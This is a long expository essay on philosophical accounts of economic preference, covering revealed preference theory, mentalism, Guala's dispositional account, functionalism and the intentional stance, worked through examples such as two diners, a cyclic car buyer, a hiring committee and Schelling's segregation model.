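# Dispositional, Functionalist and Intentional-Stance Accounts of Economic Preference

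## What economists mean by a preference

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options, such as a shopper's preference for tea over coffee or a firm's preference for one supplier over another. Economists use preferences to explain people's past choices and predict their future ones. In the standard theory, choice depends on preferences together with beliefs (what the chooser takes to be true about the options) and constraints (what the chooser can afford or reach). Economists apply the theory to shoppers and investors, but also to households, committees and laboratory animals.

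Economists mostly agree on the mathematics of preferences but disagree about what it describes. Some take a preference to be only a pattern in what somebody chooses, while others take it to be a state of mind that helps cause the choice. The difference matters more for a household or a computer program than for a single adult buying tea, because an observer can record many of the household's or program's choices without knowing whether any mind helped produce them.

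### Rankings, numbers and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a dinner guest, Erna, who can have an apple, an orange or no dessert. Suppose she prefers the apple to the orange and the orange to nothing. Her preference relation is the full set of such pairwise comparisons. Economists write A ≻ B when she prefers A to B, A ∼ B when she is indifferent, and A ≽ B when she finds A at least as good as B.

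Economists usually impose two conditions on the preference relation. Completeness means that for any two options, Erna either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. Three options give three pairs to compare, so if she is never indifferent, she could answer in eight ways. Six of these are rankings from best to worst. The other two are circular, such as preferring apple to orange, orange to nothing and nothing to apple, and transitivity excludes them.

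Real people break both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Economists mostly treat completeness as a convenient simplification, but many regard transitivity as part of being rational. The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". If Erna preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay ten cents for each swap to something she liked better, a trader could sell her three swaps that left her with the option she started with and thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will go on paying however much she has already lost, which is open to dispute.

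A utility function replaces the ranking with numbers. Give the apple 3, the orange 2 and nothing 1, and the larger number always goes with the preferred option. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would do equally well, because only their order counts. For a finite list of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. To say that Erna maximises utility is therefore to say that she takes the highest option in her ranking. Nineteenth-century economists had used "utility" for an amount of pleasure, but Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure it accurately and that economists should make do with comparisons. (Where the options are gambles, economists can construct utility numbers whose differences also carry information, but these too start from preferences.)

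So far we have derived choices from a ranking, but the weak axiom of revealed preference is a condition on choices alone. If a person chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both. Suppose Erna takes the apple when she can have an apple, an orange or nothing. At another dinner the basket holds one last apple and no orange, and she takes nothing out of politeness. Her two choices break the axiom, and no single ranking can yield both, since it would have to put the apple both above and below nothing. If her choices from every possible set of these three options had satisfied the axiom, an economist could have written down a complete and transitive ranking that yields them all.

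To show that Erna's choices are consistent, an economist can redescribe the options so that "the last apple" and "an apple from a full basket" count as different things. That seems the right response, but only somebody with some idea of how Erna sees the situation would think of it, and this raises the problem of interpretation.

### Patterns in choices or states of mind

Behaviourists about preference hold that the ranking only redescribes choices. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2019) traces the view's best-known application to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson proposed to derive the theory of consumer demand from a restriction on choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The restriction, the weak axiom in its first wording, was that a consumer who selects one batch of goods over another does not at the same time select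 the second over the first. Hendrik Houthakker and Sydney Afriat completed the mathematics. Houthakker showed in 1950 that further restrictions on choices yield everything that the theory of ordinal utility (in which only order counts) implies about demand. Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices, so a programme meant to remove utility from economics ended up providing the tools for computing it.

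It is doubtful that Samuelson was much of a behaviourist. *Not a behaviorist* (Moscati 2019) examines his work from his doctoral years at Harvard and finds that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. The label "revealed preference" has also come to cover several ideas. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes a research programme, a thesis about evidence (economists should consult only choices) and a thesis about what preferences are. Only the last is behaviourism in the sense that matters here, since an economist who consults only choices can still think they are evidence of something else.

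The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose 2008 essay on "mindless economics" set off much of the recent debate, give the bluntest modern definition. An individual prefers x to y "if and only if, given the opportunity, the individual would choose x over y" (quoted in Moscati 2021, *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*). This defines a technical term, so a behaviourist economist can still say in everyday conversation that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she is describing her own mind.

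There is a decent case for treating preferences as shorthand for choices. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, argues that one can do so without accepting the more dubious doctrines that have been associated with the idea. The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds practical reasons. Economists mostly have choice data, they know little about the processes that lead to a choice, and a theory that doesn't specify those processes can apply to many kinds of chooser.

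Mentalists reply that preferences are real states which help to cause choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) compares them to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists take to exist although nobody observes them directly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has given the most detailed account of which mental state a preference might be. He describes it as a total comparative evaluation, closer to a judgement than to a craving. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and total because it includes everything the person regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. On taste alone, Erna ranks the last apple above going without, but her total ranking also counts politeness and puts the apple below. On Hausman's account, economists mean the total ranking, because that is the one her choice follows.

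Critics find Hausman's view of preferences as total evaluations too intellectual. Angner (2018) argues in *What Preferences Really Are* that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of this kind, and Moscati agrees that economists in practice treat them more like simple desires whose origin they leave others to explain. Hausman replies that a total evaluation can rest on a whim. "Total" means only that whatever affects the choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking. This makes the view easier to accept, but it also makes the word "evaluation" less informative.

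Mentalists have two further arguments against the behaviourist. The first is that people have preferences among things they cannot choose between. The buyer of a raffle ticket would rather win the car than the toaster, and game theorists routinely assume that players rank outcomes which depend on what other players do. Gul and Pesendorfer can answer that the buyer *would* take the car if someone offered both, but that claim goes beyond any record of choices. The second argument is that if preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means only that she chose it because she chose it. This argument is weaker against a preference understood as a pattern of choices over many meals, since the pattern at least supports a prediction about the next one, but it does not explain why the pattern continues.

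### Two diners and a circle

The most damaging objection to behaviourism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala illustrates this with two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent believes both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. An observer would see them make the same choice, even though their preferences are opposite.

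Setting out the possible combinations shows how little the observer has learned.

| The diner prefers | The diner believes | The diner goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Vesuvio | both are open | Vesuvio |
| Vesuvio | Vesuvio is closed | Bella Napoli (Tony) |
| Bella Napoli | both are open | Bella Napoli (Vincent) |
| Bella Napoli | Vesuvio is closed | Bella Napoli |

A visit to Bella Napoli rules out the first row and leaves the other three standing. If the observer knows that the diner believes both restaurants to be open, only Vincent's row remains and the preference follows. If the observer knows instead that the diner prefers Vesuvio, only Tony's row remains and the belief follows. Each inference needs the other's conclusion as a premise. (Even a known preference may not help: Vincent would go to Bella Napoli whatever he thought about Vesuvio, so his choice carries no news about that belief.)

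More observations of the same kind do not necessarily break the circle, since beliefs may differ from one evening to the next. The same problem arises outside restaurants. Two neighbours both refuse to pay towards a Christmas fair, one because he expects nobody else to pay and the other because he hates Christmas fairs. Their refusals look identical, but an economist who wants to know whether a promise of matching contributions would change anything has to know each neighbour's reason.

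The obvious fix is to count beliefs among the circumstances of choice, so that Tony's preference becomes a pattern in what he chooses when he believes both restaurants are open. Guala thinks this is good science but inconsistent with behaviourism, because it relies on the kind of psychological notion that behaviourists wanted to avoid. Defining beliefs in terms of choices would require already knowing the preferences. Thoma accepts a limited amount of mentalism about belief but keeps preferences behavioural by having economists describe the options as the chooser sees them. On that description, Vesuvio was never one of Tony's options, so his choice reveals nothing about it.

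Beck objects that a chooser believes countless things about any option, and the economist has to decide which of them belong in the description. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if its believed presence or absence would change the choice. But those are the features that the chooser's preferences respond to, so on Beck's reading the rule already relies on preferences. Thoma's version seems to survive as a way of organising the data, but the older hope of eliminating mental terms altogether does not. Economists can estimate beliefs and preferences together from choices among bets, but only by making assumptions about how the two combine.

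Economists can still use choices as evidence of preferences. Many have always read Samuelson in this milder sense, taking choices to reveal preferences without being identical to them. This reading raises the question of what a preference is.

### Why asking does not settle it

For most purposes, it would be enough to ask Tony, who would say that he likes Vesuvio better and thought it was closed. But self-report has problems as a general account of preference, even for people. An economist can treat Tony's answer as more behaviour, which needs interpreting like the rest, or as a report of what is in his mind, which is only as reliable as his access to it.

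Introspection may not reveal every preference that economic theory attributes to an agent. Thoma describes an agent who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent both choices with one consistent ranking, an economist needs finely described options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". But on the first morning the agent just notices that she feels like coffee, without thinking of the option in those terms. Thoma concludes that preferences in the economist's sense are not conscious attitudes, and favours a behavioural interpretation. Beck suggests instead that the preference might be the whole mechanism behind both choices, with only parts of it accessible to consciousness. Introspection cannot settle the disagreement, because Thoma and Beck agree on what the agent is aware of.

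Economists ascribe preferences to firms, and routinely to households, even though there may be nobody to ask about a group's preferences. In another of Guala's examples, Vince prefers mountain holidays, Margie prefers the sea, and the family has adopted a rule of spending half the holiday at each. An economist would represent the family by a utility function in which the two kinds of resort go together in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. Neither Vince nor Margie has that preference, so even perfect reports of their own wishes would not include the household's ranking. Hausman has since granted to Guala that choosers other than individual people can have preferences in this sense, which means the evaluative view covers only human preferences.

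### Three accounts between the poles

The first solution is to treat a preference as a disposition. By Guala's definition, a system is disposed to do B in circumstances C when its causal properties make it do B if C occurs. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and Tony is disposed to go to Vesuvio even when he believes it is closed, because he would go if he believed it was open. Guala therefore calls preferences *belief-dependent* dispositions. The mechanism underlying a disposition is its causal basis. One can know that a vase is fragile without knowing this basis, which lies in the structure of glass.

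Different mechanisms can also underlie the same disposition, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Suppose Tony once fell ill after a pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times, once from nausea, once after thinking it over, and once from habit. Guala holds that an economist may ascribe a single preference across the three refusals. By the same reasoning, the underlying mechanism could be a committee's voting rule or a robot's machinery, so Guala denies that preferences are always mental.

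Functionalists identify a state by the role it plays among other states. For Dietrich and List, the role of beliefs is to represent the world to an agent, and the role of preferences is to motivate the agent's actions. Whatever plays the motivating role is a preference, much as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it contains springs or quartz. Functionalists also accept multiple realisability, but they conclude that preferences are mental states, in a sense of "mental" that does not require a human brain. How far this differs from a dispositional account is disputed. Clarke (2020) argues in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about dispositions that link inputs to outputs.

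For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to take the intentional stance towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that does what its beliefs and desires make rational. The observer in front of Bella Napoli takes this stance when she expects Tony to walk to Vesuvio once he hears that it is open. The economist and philosopher Don Ross applies the idea to economics. His *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics* (2025) describes preferences and beliefs as attributed from outside, not as representations stored within the agent. In earlier work, Ross held that preferences are real, not fictions, where ascribing them helps to explain and predict behaviour in a way that nothing else does.

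All three accounts loosen the tie between preferences and human minds, which raises the question of whether they apply to artificial systems as they do to people. A booking program might rank Vesuvio first but reserve a table at Bella Napoli because it finds Vesuvio listed as closed. If the listing were corrected, it would reserve at Vesuvio. Some mentalists would say that the program has no preference, only outputs that resemble one. Guala, who counts robots among the things that can have preferences, has reason to say that it prefers Vesuvio as Tony does, though on a different causal basis. A functionalist would ask whether anything inside the program functions as a belief and anything else as a preference. Ross would ask whether we can predict the program's behavior better by ascribing preferences to it than by describing its rules, and with so simple a program we may not be able to. Cases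 are harder when a program's choices shift with the wording of the request. It is then unclear which ranking to ascribe to it, if any, and people's choices sometimes shift in this way too.

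## Guala's dispositional account, tested on a car buyer and a hiring committee

Guala puts his account into a formula that covers dispositions of every kind:

C [+ causal basis] → B

C stands for the circumstances that trigger the disposition and B for the behaviour that follows. For Tony the diner, C is a choice between two pizzerias together with the belief that both are open, and B is going to Vesuvio. The basis is something in Tony that his friends need not know about. The square brackets mark the part a speaker may leave unspecified.

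Behaviourists have traditionally liked dispositions because, if the circumstances and the behaviour are both observable, one can ignore the agent's internal states. Dispositions lose that attraction if the circumstances (C) include beliefs.

The pepperoni case shows why it is useful to leave the brackets unfilled. Whether Tony refuses out of nausea, deliberation or habit, C is the same (he believes the pizza has pepperoni on it) and so is B (he turns it down). Leaving the brackets unfilled is even more useful to an economist who studies demand for pepperoni across a whole city, because explaining each refusal separately would be unmanageable.

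The three mechanisms would not always produce the same behaviour, though. Suppose Tony learns that a bad mushroom had made him ill. If he refuses pepperoni because he has thought it over, he should start eating it again. If the smell makes him queasy, he may keep refusing it, and if he refuses it out of habit, he might continue until somebody points it out. So we can safely predict Tony's behaviour from "Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni" only where the possible mechanisms would lead to the same choice. Guala accepts something close to this when he says that knowing more about the causal basis usually helps economists to model the disposition correctly.

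Salt has dispositions but no preferences, so Guala also needs a way to tell preferences from other dispositions. He gives no explicit definition, but his examples suggest sensitivity to costs. Tony usually dines at Vesuvio, but he would change his habits if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. A single ranking of pizzas and money explains both the habit and the switch. If no price could alter Vince's cocaine use, choice theory could not explain it, though Guala adds that even addicts' demand is rarely that rigid. Sensitivity to costs and information is a fairly undemanding test, and Guala accepts that some simple animals pass it.

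### The same cycle from two mechanisms

Guala's main argument against mentalism compares two choosers whose preferences have the same odd shape. One is a person buying a car. She can have X, Y or Z, and she cares about comfort, speed and price.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

No car is best on everything, so to rank them all the buyer would have to decide how much comfort is worth giving up for more speed or a lower price, which is hard. Instead, she compares two cars at a time and picks the one that wins on most attributes. X beats Y on comfort and speed. Y beats Z on comfort and price. Z beats X on speed and price. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which violates transitivity. Economists and psychologists have known of such cycles since the 1950s, and in experiments people tend to evaluate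 options one attribute at a time.

The other chooser is a university hiring committee with three members, who rank three candidates.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

University rules require the committee to compare candidates in pairs and settle each comparison by majority vote. Smith beats Jones with the votes of members 1 and 2, Jones beats Brown with the votes of members 1 and 3, and Brown beats Smith with the votes of members 2 and 3. This is a Condorcet cycle. The committee's table is identical to the car buyer's, with Smith in place of X, Jones in place of Y and Brown in place of Z.

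In both cases, the cycle has practical consequences that we can work out without knowing what produced it. Suppose the committee votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining candidate. If it starts with Smith and Jones, Smith wins and then loses to Brown. If it starts with Jones and Brown, Smith gets the job, and if it starts with Brown and Smith, Jones does. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore choose the winner by setting the order of the votes. A car dealer who wants to sell Z can do the same by showing the buyer X and Y first.

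However, the two cycles have quite different causal bases. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut that saves effort. Each committee member has a transitive ranking, and the cycle appears only when the voting rule combines them. Guala concludes that the remedies must differ too. A dealer or a consumer website could help the buyer by presenting the cars differently, for example by converting comfort and speed into money. The committee needs a different voting rule. Presenting the candidates differently would not help, because the committee isn't short of attention or computing power.

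Guala seems right about where to intervene, but he slightly overstates the contrast. If member 3 came to rank Smith above Brown, Smith would beat both rivals and the cycle would disappear without any change to the rule, so psychology makes some difference even here. Guala replies in a footnote that the members' evaluations cannot explain the cycle without relying heavily on the rules. That is true, and even after one member's mind changed, the committee could still produce cycles in its next search.

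The same abstract repair also works for both choosers. Each first place earns three points, each second place two and each third place one, and the options are ranked by their totals. Because totals are numbers, this ranking cannot be cyclic. With equal weights, all three cars total six, and so do all three candidates. If comfort counts double, X gets nine points, Y eight and Z seven. If member 1's points count double, Smith, Jones and Brown likewise get nine, eight and seven. The two cases differ in how the chooser comes to adopt the new procedure. The buyer has to be taught to weigh attributes, whereas the university has to be persuaded to amend its regulations. This fits Guala's view, since economists can use the same mathematics to study the shape of the preferences in both cases and then turn to different sciences for their basis. His slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering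 for robots, and psychology for humans".

Guala argues that the committee can have information of its own, in reply to the suspicion that its preferences are non-mental only because its beliefs are really those of its members. The committee works from CVs, references and interviews, and its rules may exclude some of what the members know. Suppose all three members have heard a rumour that Smith is about to accept another job, but they may not take rumours into account. C for the committee contains what is in the file, so the committee will vote as though Smith were available, whatever the members privately think.

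Functionalists can still call the committee's state mental, because they do not reserve that word for human psychology. Guala answers that calling it mental would help economists only if a single science of the mental explained the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he doubts there will be one. This is an argument about how to organise research, and a functionalist could accept most of it while still calling the state mental.

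### Explaining choices and explaining preferences

Behavioural economics looks like a problem for Guala, since its practitioners have spent decades bringing psychology into the theory of choice. His test case is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to account for experiments on risky decisions. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. (The theory also has people distort probabilities, which Guala sets aside because it concerns beliefs.)

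Suppose losses count twice as much as gains. Someone with $1,000 considers a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100. Its value to her is ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25, so she turns it down, although on average it would leave her $25 richer. Now suppose she has already written off $100 and thinks of herself as having $900. Turning down the toss then counts as a gain of 100. Taking it would leave her with $900 or $1,150, which she sees as gains of 0 and 250, for a value of 125. She now takes the toss because her reference point has changed, although the sums of money are the same.

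Guala denies that preferences have now become psychological, though mentalists might say they have. The numbers in the example describe how she is disposed to choose, just as an ordinary utility function would. Psychology comes in separately, to explain why the function has that shape. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editing phase in which people simplify the options before evaluating them, for instance by "coding" outcomes as gains or losses and "cancelling" features that the options share. Others look for underlying causes, and suggest that the brain processes gains and losses in different places, or that losses mattered more to creatures living close to starvation.

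Preferences therefore explain choices in the theory of choice, and are themselves what psychologists try to explain when they study editing or loss aversion. The car buyer fits this pattern well, because her cyclic preferences explain why the order of the showroom visits decides which car she buys, and her shortcut explains the cycle. The committee's voting rule explains its cycle in the same way.

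On this reading, if the reference point is the amount in somebody's bank account, it can go into C as an ordinary fact about the circumstances. But the woman who had written off $100 differed from her earlier self in how she thought about her money, and it is not obvious that any of her beliefs about the options had changed. If none had, "belief-dependent" is too narrow, and Guala would have to let preferences depend more generally on how the chooser represents the situation. That need not lead back to mentalism, because a firm could have a reference point too, such as last year's budget. But more of the psychology then enters the description of the choice than Guala's separation of levels suggests.

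### Many tracks, masks and finks

The formula has a single B, but a preference can show itself in many ways. Philosophers now call such dispositions multi-track, and Gilbert Ryle drew attention to them in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Sugar's solubility typically shows itself in one way, but hardness shows itself in several, since a hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck and hurts anyone who walks into it. Ryle thought that most interesting traits of people are multi-track, and pointed out that Jane Austen needed a whole novel's worth of situations to show one character's pride.

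Guala mentions Ryle only in passing and does not use the term, but his account implies the idea. Tony's preference for Vesuvio leads him to Vesuvio on a normal evening, but to Bella Napoli when he believes Vesuvio is closed or if Vesuvio becomes five dollars more expensive. More recently, the philosopher Barbara Vetter has argued that any disposition whose trigger is a quantity must have infinitely many tracks, one for each value. Prices are quantities, so this would apply to nearly every preference that economists study.

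The number of tracks also depends on whether the preference is transitive. Someone with a transitive ranking of three cars has a definite choice from each pair and from all three. The car buyer's shortcut determines her choice from each pair but not from all three, because no car beats both of the others. To predict what she will do when all three are on offer, one has to know what she falls back on.

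A harder question is what makes several tracks parts of one preference. The buyer's three choices all come from one shortcut, so if she gave it up, all three might change. But Guala cannot always appeal to a shared mechanism, because he ascribes one preference to Tony across three refusals that have different mechanisms. His best answer is probably that tracks belong together if we can predict some of them from others. If we could not predict Tony's choices at one set of prices from his choices at another, we would have little reason to ascribe to him a single preference between the two restaurants.

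*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* describes a music fan whose utilities and expectations show up in her excitement and disappointment as well as in her choices. Similarly, the neighbours Tony and Vince both refuse to pay for the Christmas fair, but Tony regrets that it will not take place, while Vince is glad to be rid of it. Beck points out that Tony's regret is evidence, before anyone else has contributed, that he would pay if he expected others to. On Guala's account, regret is best treated as a sign of the causal basis of such a preference in people. It cannot be part of what every preference is, because committees do not feel regret.

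Dispositions can also fail to show when their trigger occurs. A glass packed in foam stays fragile, but the foam keeps it from breaking when someone drops the box. Philosophers call the foam a mask. A fink instead removes the disposition as soon as the trigger occurs. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the current in a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but touching it with a conductor would never reveal this.

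Preferences can be both masked and finked. If Tony means to book a table at Vesuvio but dials the wrong number and ends up at Bella Napoli, the slip masks his preference. For a fink, suppose that member 1 of the hiring committee once supervised Smith, and that the rules require former supervisors to withdraw when their student reaches a final vote. As constituted, the committee would choose Smith over Jones by two votes to one. But calling the final vote eliminates that majority, because member 1 must withdraw and the other two are split.

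Guala leaves these complications aside. He notes that claims about dispositions usually include an unstated "other things being equal". For example, petrol burns at high temperatures only if there is oxygen. Taken literally, his definition fails in Tony's case, because the trigger occurred and the behaviour did not follow. Adding "unless something interferes" repairs the definition but also makes it easier to protect a bad ascription, since anybody can be said to prefer anything if every contrary choice is put down to interference.

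One economist could say that Erna prefers the last apple to nothing and that politeness masks this preference. Another could say, with Hausman, that politeness belongs in her ranking and that she prefers to leave the apple. Both predict that she will leave it. It seems reasonable to count something as a mask only if we can identify it independently of the failed prediction and the predicted choice returns when it is gone. Tony's misdialling easily meets both conditions. Erna's politeness meets them too, but it can also be outweighed, as preferences can (she might take the apple if she were hungry enough), which is a reason to include it in her ranking instead.

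### The dormitive power of opium

In a play by Molière, a medical candidate explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. Critics often use this example to argue that dispositional explanations are empty, and Guala agrees that it doesn't explain *how* opium works. "She chose X over Y because she was disposed to" has the same problem.

The phrase still carries some information. If a patient has taken opium, drunk wine and stayed up all night, a doctor can use it to work out which of these to blame and what to expect when the next patient takes opium. Guala compares "preference" with "force" in physics. Gravity and electromagnetism are different forces, but a physicist who knows only the total force on an object can calculate how it will accelerate without knowing where the force comes from.

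Beck gives a more detailed answer, based on what the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call program explanations. Such an explanation cites a higher-level property that ensures one of several lower-level causes is present, but doesn't specify which. Thoma's agent, for example, drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. An economist who has watched only her ordinary days might give coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. This fits the observed choices but is wrong as a claim about what produces them, because it excludes any mechanism that would make her switch to tea before a meeting. The claim about what produces her choices therefore has content, since it can be wrong even when it fits every choice observed.

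How informative a preference explanation is depends on how many choices it covers. Beck admits that citing a preference gives little information about a single choice by a single person, and argues that the same is true of citing a consciously formed evaluation. A utility function that covers many choices rules out most of the mechanisms that could have produced them. The charge that preference explanations are empty therefore holds for careless uses, such as naming "loss aversion" to explain one refused bet. It is much weaker when an economist estimates a preference from some tracks of a disposition and predicts others.

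### A return to revealed preference?

If preferences are dispositions to choose, Guala may have rebuilt revealed preference theory with hypothetical choices in place of actual ones. The behavioural view that Thoma (2021) describes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* already includes hypothetical choices, since preferring a to b means roughly that one chooses a over b, or would if faced with the choice. Her practical reasons for treating the mechanisms as a black box resemble Guala's. Beliefs don't distinguish the two views either, because Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, allows them in the description of the options.

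The two views may make no practical difference to someone estimating demand from sales data, but they differ over what the estimates describe. For Thoma, a preference redescribes choices and does not cause them. It can still give what she calls a thin kind of explanation, by showing how one choice fits into a pattern. The economist Ian Little defended this idea in 1949 by comparing preferences to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though cartographers drew it only from that terrain. For Guala, a preference is a state of the chooser whose causal basis produces the choices.

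Because of the fink, the hiring committee would be deadlocked in a final vote between Smith and Jones. On a simple hypothetical-choice view, it therefore has no preference for Smith. On a dispositional view, it has one until somebody calls the vote, because two of its three members support Smith and the rule would turn their support into a decision. A revealed preference theorist could reply that the committee without member 1 is a different chooser. That seems fair, but to give this reply she has to look at what produces the choices, which she had hoped to treat as a black box.

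Beck has a further argument that a pattern of choices is not enough. It uses the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk:

L ≽ L′ if and only if pL + (1 − p)L″ ≽ pL′ + (1 − p)L″

L, L′ and L″ are lotteries and p is a probability. In words, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which one a person prefers. If she prefers coffee to tea, she should also prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads to one that gives her tea on heads, if both give her nothing on tails.

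The woman's choice of coffee and her choice of the coffee toss have a common cause, which the behaviourist has no term for because he treats preferences as choices. If the first choice caused the second, changing only the first ought to change the second. But if she reached for the coffee and took the tea by accident, nobody would expect her to choose the tea toss next, because whatever made her reach for the coffee would still be there. To change both choices, one would have to change that cause.

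Beck uses this argument to support the view that preferences are states distinct from choices, and favours a functionalist version of that view, but the argument supports Guala's dispositional version equally well. It also shows what Thoma gives up, though it does not refute her behavioural view, since she never claims that one choice causes another. Guala's account therefore reduces to revealed preference theory only if one ignores the brackets in his formula.

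### Whether dispositions can be causes

Guala had already argued in *Are preferences for real?* (2012), as Beck recounts, that economists treat preferences as causes of choice and that a choice cannot cause itself. His own account avoids that problem but raises another. A wave of nausea made Tony refuse pepperoni the first time. If the nausea fully caused the refusal, it is hard to see what the disposition contributed.

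One answer is that causes are difference-makers. If Tony had not felt sick that evening, he might still have refused the pizza after thinking it over, but without the preference he would have eaten it. On this view the preference is more plausibly the cause than the nausea, because the refusal depended on it more closely. The argument works only if another mechanism would have led Tony to refuse without the nausea. On that first evening he had not yet formed the habit, and it is unclear whether he would have deliberated.

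In *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the most sustained case that behavioural dispositions can be causes. She credits Guala with the idea but applies it to revealed preferences, which she interprets as dispositions to choose. She replies to economists such as Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference theory but calls it a fallacy to say that somebody chose b *because* its utility was higher.

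Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing. Two groups, dogs and cats, live on a grid with at most one animal per cell. Each animal has a tolerance threshold F, the minimum share of its neighbours that it requires to be its own kind. A dog with a threshold of 0.4 and five neighbours stays if two of them are dogs (40 per cent). If only one is (20 per cent), it moves to the nearest empty cell that meets its threshold. The animals keep moving until the pattern settles. When the groups are about equal in size and have the same threshold, they end up randomly mixed if F is below one third and segregated if F is above it.

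In the model, lowering the thresholds enough would prevent segregation. If causes are things on which outcomes depend in this way, the disposition to move is a cause. Residents who dislike the other group can have the same threshold as residents who enjoy a mixed neighbourhood as long as 40 per cent of it is like them, and the resulting pattern is then the same. Vredenburgh does not require such dispositions to be transitive. The agent need only choose consistently in the same kind of context, so the cyclical car buyer would also qualify.

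Vredenburgh gives three conditions under which a behavioural disposition can explain choices better than a psychological preference does:

- Different psychological mechanisms produce the same disposition, and the outcome would be much the same whichever of them was at work.
- The disposition lies at the boundary between agent and environment, so that researchers cannot cleanly separate the two. Traders who respond to market prices, for example, act on information that none of them holds in full.
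- The environment leaves the agent little room. The economist Herbert Simon described an ant whose path home across a beach looks complicated because the beach is complicated. Given that the ant wants to get home, the dunes and pebbles explain most of its route.

The weak point is explaining how one could change a disposition while holding everything else fixed. Vredenburgh considers a school programme to make people more tolerant, and notes that it might lower some pupils' thresholds and raise others'. She therefore relies on interventions that are only logically possible. She thinks this is enough, since we also say that the moon causes the tides although we cannot move it. This is a fair defence of the claim that dispositions *can* be causes. But astronomers can use well-tested laws to work out what a different moon would do, while Schelling's grid leaves out house prices, incomes and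 discrimination by institutions. The grid shows how such preferences could produce segregation, but we need separate evidence to tell whether they did so in a particular city.

Vredenburgh also grants that a psychological explanation is often better for one person's choice of one option. This applies to the car buyer, who faces few constraints. Her shortcut explains why she came home with Z better than her cycle does. The committee comes closer to meeting the conditions. Its voting rule belongs to the university as much as to the committee, and it lets the members settle the matter only by pairwise votes. Many different opinions about research and teaching could lie behind the same three rankings. We can explain why Brown got the job after a first vote between Smith and Jones without those opinions, but we need the cycle and the order of the votes.

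## The functionalist account, tested on a bettor's choices

On Guala's account, economists can ascribe a preference without knowing what produces it. Functionalists allow this too, but they define a preference by what it does in combination with other states, which looks circular. If a preference is whatever moves an agent to act given its beliefs, and a belief is whatever steers an agent towards what it prefers, each definition relies on the other. The same problem arose with the two diners, but here it affects the definitions. Two ideas from the philosopher Frank Ramsey help. One is a way for a theory to define several terms at once, and the other is a way to measure a bettor's beliefs and preferences together from her choices.

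### Names in a detective story

The philosopher David Lewis turned Ramsey's first idea into a general account of mental states. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) explains it with a murder mystery. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and much else. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story because they know all the other words. If they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This is a deduction, not a further hypothesis, because the detective used each name for whoever did the corresponding deeds.

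The deeds the story assigns to Y make up a role, and Peacock occupies it. The detective could have left out the names and said that there are three people such that the first gave the third a lead pipe, the second set a bomb, and so on. Philosophers call this version the theory's Ramsey sentence. It contains only words the guests already knew, but it explains the murder equally well.

In symbols, let T[t] be the theory, with t standing for all its new terms together. Replacing the new terms with variables gives T[x], and the Ramsey sentence is

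∃x T[x]

which means that some set of things fits the theory. Lewis, who had already set out the method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), adds that exactly one set fits, and defines the new terms as names for its members:

t = the one x such that T[x]

None of the new terms appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is not circular, even though the roles refer to one another.

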